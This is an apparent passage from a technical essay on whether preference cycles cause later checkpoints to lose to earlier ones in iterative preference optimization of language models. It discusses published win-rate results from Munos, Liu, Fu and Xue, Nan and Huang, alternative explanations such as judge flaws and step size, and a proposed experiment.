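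Narrow cycles are hard to detect by comparing versions head to head. On the curve through (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the three-response cycle with a = 0.3, we calculate that the later of two versions a quarter of a loop apart wins only about 52.4% of comparisons. Detecting this difference reliably takes about 3,300 comparisons per pair of versions, or about half a million for a round-robin of 18 versions. Wide cycles, such as the cycle of best replies, are much easier to detect.

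The run also has to be long enough to show a reversal. In the earlier example, where one loop takes 37 rounds, even an 18-round run would end just before the first reversal.

Averaging over prompts can hide cycles too. If one prompt in ten follows the narrow cycle above and the model improves by half a point on the rest, the later version wins overall however far apart the checkpoints are, even where it loses on the cyclic prompts. When versions are far apart, results from prompts that cycle at different speeds also cancel out. A developer would need to sample many responses to each prompt and run the test on each prompt separately to detect these cycles.

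The round-robin gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so the second half of the test is a search for a stronger opponent. The developer freezes the final version and trains a new model to beat it. This search can fail to find a strong opponent even when one exists, so it makes sense to repeat it from several starting points. In the summarization experiment described earlier, Munos and colleagues trained one model specifically to beat the initial model, but their self-play model beat the initial model more often.

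### A round-robin between methods

Munos and colleagues published results for every pairing of 14 models, but the models came from different methods rather than from checkpoints of one run. They gave each trained model 10,000 updates on a summarization task. The self-play methods used a pairwise preference model with 3 billion parameters for training. PaLM 2, a much larger language model from Google, then judged 2,000 comparisons for each pair, with a sampling error of up to 2.3 percentage points.

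| Model | Win rate over the initial model | Win rate over self-play | Best win rate of any other model against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 98.3% | – | 59.2% |
| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% | 47.0% |
| Best response to the initial model | 94.3% | 21.1% | 85.2% |
| Nash-EMA, decay 0.999, last policy | 97.0% | 44.5% | 60.9% |
| Nash-EMA, decay 0.999, averaged weights | 97.7% | 46.4% | 60.0% |
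| Nash-EMA, decay 0.9995, last policy | 96.1% | 36.2% | 73.0% |
| Nash-EMA, decay 0.9995, averaged weights | 98.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | 99.0% | 51.1% | 59.8% |

The mixing weight is the initial model's share in Nash-MD's opponent. With a weight of 0.125, Nash-MD beats all 13 other models, which makes it the Condorcet winner of this group. Performance eventually drops as the weight increases, and at 0.75 Nash-MD wins only 31% of its comparisons with self-play because its opponent is close to the frozen initial model.

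The Nash-EMA results are mixed. With the longer memory, the model with averaged weights beats the last policy from the same run 65.9% of the time. We would expect this if the last policy were swinging around a good average, but averaging weights can also help by smoothing out noisy updates. With the shorter memory, the averaged model wins only 48% of the time. Both averaged models lose to Nash-MD with mixing weight 0.125. Munos and colleagues suggest that averaged weights may approximate the mixture of past policies poorly.

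The round-robin contains a few cycles, all among four closely matched models. For example, the reward-trained model beats self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beats the longer-memory Nash-EMA average 51.2% of the time, and that average beats the reward-trained model 51.0% of the time. No win rate among these four models is more than 1.2 points from 50%, so sampling error could explain all the cycles. We also found no cycles in the comparisons that Munos and colleagues made with the training judge.

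A single score per model predicts some of the large differences. If we convert each model's win rate over the initial model into a Bradley–Terry score, the self-play model should beat the best-response model 78% of the time, and the measured rate is 78.9%. The reward-trained model should beat the best-response model 86% of the time, and the measured rate is 85.2%. The best-response model could therefore simply be worse, and cyclic preferences aren't needed to explain its losses.

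Munos and colleagues point out that some Nash-MD models exploit their self-play model. But the model that exploits it most also beats every other model. Only checkpoints from the self-play run could show whether its policy had been cycling.

### Longer runs

Most early experiments on language models were too short to show a slow cycle. Wu and colleagues, for example, ran SPPO for three rounds with PairRM as the judge. They reached a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 28.5% starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct and 38.8% starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They report gains of more than 11 points over the starting models, which are good results for such a small judge.

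Liu and colleagues later trained for 18 rounds and noted that runs this long had rarely been explored. They divided prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of instructions, into six sets of 10,000 and used one set per round, so each run went through all the prompts three times. They compared iterative IPO, INPO and COMAL. COMAL updated its reference policy every six rounds.

The judge in these runs averaged two Bradley–Terry reward models to imitate disagreement among annotators. If d₁ and d₂ are the differences between two responses' scores under the two models, then

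P(y ≻ y′) = ½σ(d₁) + ½σ(d₂).

This judge can't produce a majority cycle. Because 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x), the probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when d₁ + d₂ is positive. The majority therefore always favors the response with the higher sum of the two scores, and these sums rank the responses. Unless the top responses tie, every prompt has a Condorcet winner, and the idealized loop without an anchor would settle on it if the steps were small enough. The experiment is a useful test of long training runs, but it can't show whether COMAL's moving anchor prevents cycling in a language model.

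For the first six rounds of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, iterative IPO and INPO both worked best with a step size of η = 500, but from the seventh round the models deteriorated quickly at that setting. Reducing η to about 10 kept training stable but limited how much the models improved. COMAL used the larger step size for six rounds and the smaller one for the remaining twelve. Its final model beat the best iterative IPO checkpoint in 60.2% of comparisons and the best INPO checkpoint in 64.2%.

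That comparison mixes the effects of the moving anchor and the step-size schedule. A run of iterative IPO that reduced its step size after six rounds would have separated them. The Qwen runs isolate the anchor's effect better because every method kept the same step size and none became unstable. COMAL's advantage was smaller in those runs, with win rates of 56.9% against iterative IPO and 57.9% against INPO.

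The second pass over the prompts also begins in the seventh round, so repeated prompts may have contributed to the decline. But Qwen remained stable under the same repetition. Liu and colleagues suspect that Llama's extensive earlier post-training made further updates more delicate.

COMAL's lead mostly disappears when GPT-4 is the judge. On AlpacaEval, COMAL scores 53.5% with Llama, compared with 50.6% for iterative IPO, but with Qwen it scores 42.2%, compared with 42.9% for iterative IPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, iterative IPO scores higher with both models. Liu and colleagues note that Arena-Hard compares each model with one fixed opponent, which is not what COMAL optimizes. This is fair, but some of COMAL's advantage may still be specific to the judge used to train it.

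### Other reasons performance rises and then falls

A preference cycle is one of several possible causes of a decline, and each predicts a different pattern among checkpoints.

| Explanation | Latest against previous version, training judge | Latest against older versions, training judge | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference cycle | Wins | Loses to some | Performance later recovers |
| Over-optimization of a flawed judge | Wins | Wins | Scores from an independent judge fall |
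| Length bias | Wins | Wins | Responses grow and length-adjusted scores fall |
| Accumulated training errors | Ties or loses | Often loses | Cleaner labels or smaller steps help |
| Loss of diversity | Roughly ties | Wins or ties | Responses to a prompt become nearly identical |

#### Noisy labels and a drifting reference

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, attribute the decline to errors that accumulate in the reference model. A policy that has learned from wrong labels becomes the reference for the next round, so its errors carry over. Fu and Xue trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds and reversed a randomly chosen share of the preference labels. GPT-4.1-nano judged each version against the model as it was before preference training.

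| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

The model improves in every round when the labels are clean, but when 10% or 30% of them are reversed, it improves once and then gets worse. After the first round, a scalar reward model chose the preferred responses, so the underlying preferences formed a ranking. Randomly reversing fewer than half of the labels doesn't change which response wins more often, so it can't create a majority cycle.

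The drop from 61.5% to 59.7% is smaller than the sampling error of each win rate, which is about three points on a test set of 1,000 prompts. The evidence is stronger on prompts from a different dataset, where the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. A length-adjusted score against GPT-4.1-nano's responses also fell, from 28.7% to 23.4%.

Fu and Xue's remedy is to replace the reference with a weighted average of the weights of all versions so far. With 10% label noise, this merging raised the third-round win rate to 68.4%. It also raised the rate with clean labels, from 63.9% to 70.8%, so it must do more than stop label noise from accumulating. The older versions in the reference may restrain the policy in the same way as an anchor.

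#### Steps that are too large

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, found a more severe failure. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO for three rounds, varying the step size and running each setting three times. GPT-4o-mini judged the results below.

| INPO step size η | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
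| Starting model | 34.8% | 6.64 | 36.4% |
| 133 | 53.7% | 6.99 | 50.8% |
| 267 | 52.1% | 6.92 | 48.6% |
| 533 | 46.3% | 6.47 | 38.7% |
| 1,067 | 30.2% | 5.38 | 17.7% |

MT-Bench scores answers to 80 two-turn questions. At the largest step, the model ended all three runs with lower scores on every benchmark than it had at the start.

The training judge was again a scalar reward model. A response with a higher score has a higher win rate against any opponent, so exact INPO updates of any step size would leave the model better than it started by the judge's standard. The collapse must come from something other than the update formula, such as poor fitting or a judge that scores unusual text inaccurately.

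Nan and colleagues emphasize poor exploration. INPO learns only from responses its current policy generates, and they construct a game in which INPO needs exponentially many samples to find an important response when the KL penalty is weak. Their alternative, DENPO, adds a term that raises the probability of the model's own recent responses and trains an adversary to help choose the comparisons. At the step size where INPO collapsed, DENPO scored 58.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Because DENPO both adds this term and selects its training pairs differently, the result doesn't show which change prevented the collapse.

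#### Flaws in the judge

In the results of Munos and colleagues, most of the self-play model's advantage over the reward-trained model is specific to its own judge. The self-play model wins 74% of the time under the preference model used to train it, but 49% under PaLM 2. The 74% figure includes KL penalties, but these can account for only about 2.5 points of the gap, because the reward-trained model still beats the initial model 97.5% of the time after its penalty.

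Wu and colleagues also report that when they used iterative DPO and IPO to optimize for PairRM's preferences, performance on other benchmarks tended to decline over successive rounds. This decline is weak evidence of a cycle unless the training judge also prefers an older version of the model to the latest one.

Length bias pushes a policy steadily in one direction rather than around a cycle, because preferring longer text amounts to ranking responses by length. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that training with one pairwise judge, the General Preference Model (GPM), tends to produce longer responses.

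Progress could also stop without any cycle if the model's responses become less diverse. Liu and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and trained on the best and worst. If the five become nearly identical, the judge's errors mostly determine which are picked as best and worst, and the model starts to learn from noise. Measuring how much the responses vary in each round would help identify this problem.

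### How cyclic the preferences are

Whether cycling matters in practice depends on how much of the judge's preference is cyclic. Huang and colleagues separate preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Let s(y,y′) be the log-odds that y beats y′, and let r(y) be the average of s(y,y′) over all responses y′. Then

s(y,y′) = [r(y) − r(y′)] + c(y,y′),

where the remainder c averages to zero for every response. With Bradley–Terry preferences, c is zero everywhere. In the three-response cycle, every r is zero and the preference is entirely cyclic.

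We applied the same idea to the PaLM 2 comparisons of Munos and colleagues, using margins instead of log-odds and leaving out the initial model, which loses almost every comparison. A single score for each of the 13 remaining models accounts for about 98.5% of the squared margins, and sampling error would produce more than a quarter of the rest. Averaged over prompts, the preferences between models are therefore very close to a ranking, though individual prompts could still have strong cycles that don't show up in the averages.

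Huang and colleagues built a preference model on this decomposition, called HRC, with one output for the scores and another for the cyclic part. They tested it on constructed data in which one response beats three others that form a cycle. During training, accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, and then to nearly 100%. It plateaued at 75% because a model that has learned only which response is best gets three of the six pairs right and guesses the rest.

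The benefit is much smaller on ordinary preference data. Huang and colleagues trained on 80,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench 2, where a judge must pick the correct answer from four.

| Preference model | Based on Gemma-2B | Based on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| GPM, better of two sizes | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| HRC, better of two sizes | 57.6% | 71.0% |

Since the benchmark has correct answers, these gains don't measure cycles in human judgment. The learned cyclic part also isn't purely cyclic. Separating it from the ranking requires HRC's response vectors to average to zero, and Huang and colleagues found that the vectors didn't. They acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore capture some of the ranking.

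DSPPO, a training method for language models, changes the weights of the cyclic and transitive parts of the preference signal over time. In the three rounds of its main experiments, the cyclic part has 0%, 29% and 42% of its normal weight, while the transitive part has more than its normal weight throughout. With the Gemma-based judge, this schedule, which mostly suppresses the cyclic part, gave a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 43.0% when both parts had their normal weight.

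Munos and colleagues provide another indirect measurement. Their pairwise model agreed with human choices about 78% of the time on a test set of summaries, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. A reward model's scores can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. If the whole difference came from cycles and the majorities were nearly unanimous, about 6% of test pairs would belong to a cycle. This estimate is very rough, because the pairwise model may have other advantages or may have missed some cycles.

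Measuring cycles directly takes more comparisons per prompt than most preference datasets provide. A dataset with only one pair of responses per prompt, like the one Fu and Xue started from, can't contain a cycle for any prompt. Judging each of the three pairs among three responses once is not enough either, because a judge choosing at random between equally good responses would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Distinguishing a two-to-one majority from an even split would take about 70 judgments per pair, or roughly 210 for a single set of three responses.

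### Two readings of the evidence

The models of Munos and colleagues fall almost exactly on one scale, and judges that can represent preference cycles are only slightly more accurate than judges that can't. One interpretation is that such cycles are rare or weak in practice. If so, cycling is a minor concern for everyday assistants, and developers should worry first about flawed judges, noisy labels and oversized training steps.

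The other possibility is that the experiments could not have detected cycles. Wu and colleagues used a judge whose preferences can cycle, but they trained for only three rounds. Liu and colleagues trained for 18 rounds but used a judge whose majorities always form a ranking. The self-play run of Munos and colleagues was best suited to reveal cycles because it used a pairwise judge and 10,000 updates, but their comparisons include only its final policy.

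The first reading seems better supported for average performance across many prompts, since the reported declines have causes that don't require a cycle. For individual prompts, especially those that groups of people disagree about, there is too little evidence to favor either reading.

A small experiment could test whether cyclic preferences cause later versions of a model to lose to older ones. Researchers could choose a few hundred prompts whose responses form cycles under repeated judgments, train on them for several dozen rounds and compare all the checkpoints with each other. They could then repeat the run with the cyclic part of the judge's preferences removed and everything else unchanged. If later versions lost to older ones only in the first run, cyclic preferences would be the likely cause.
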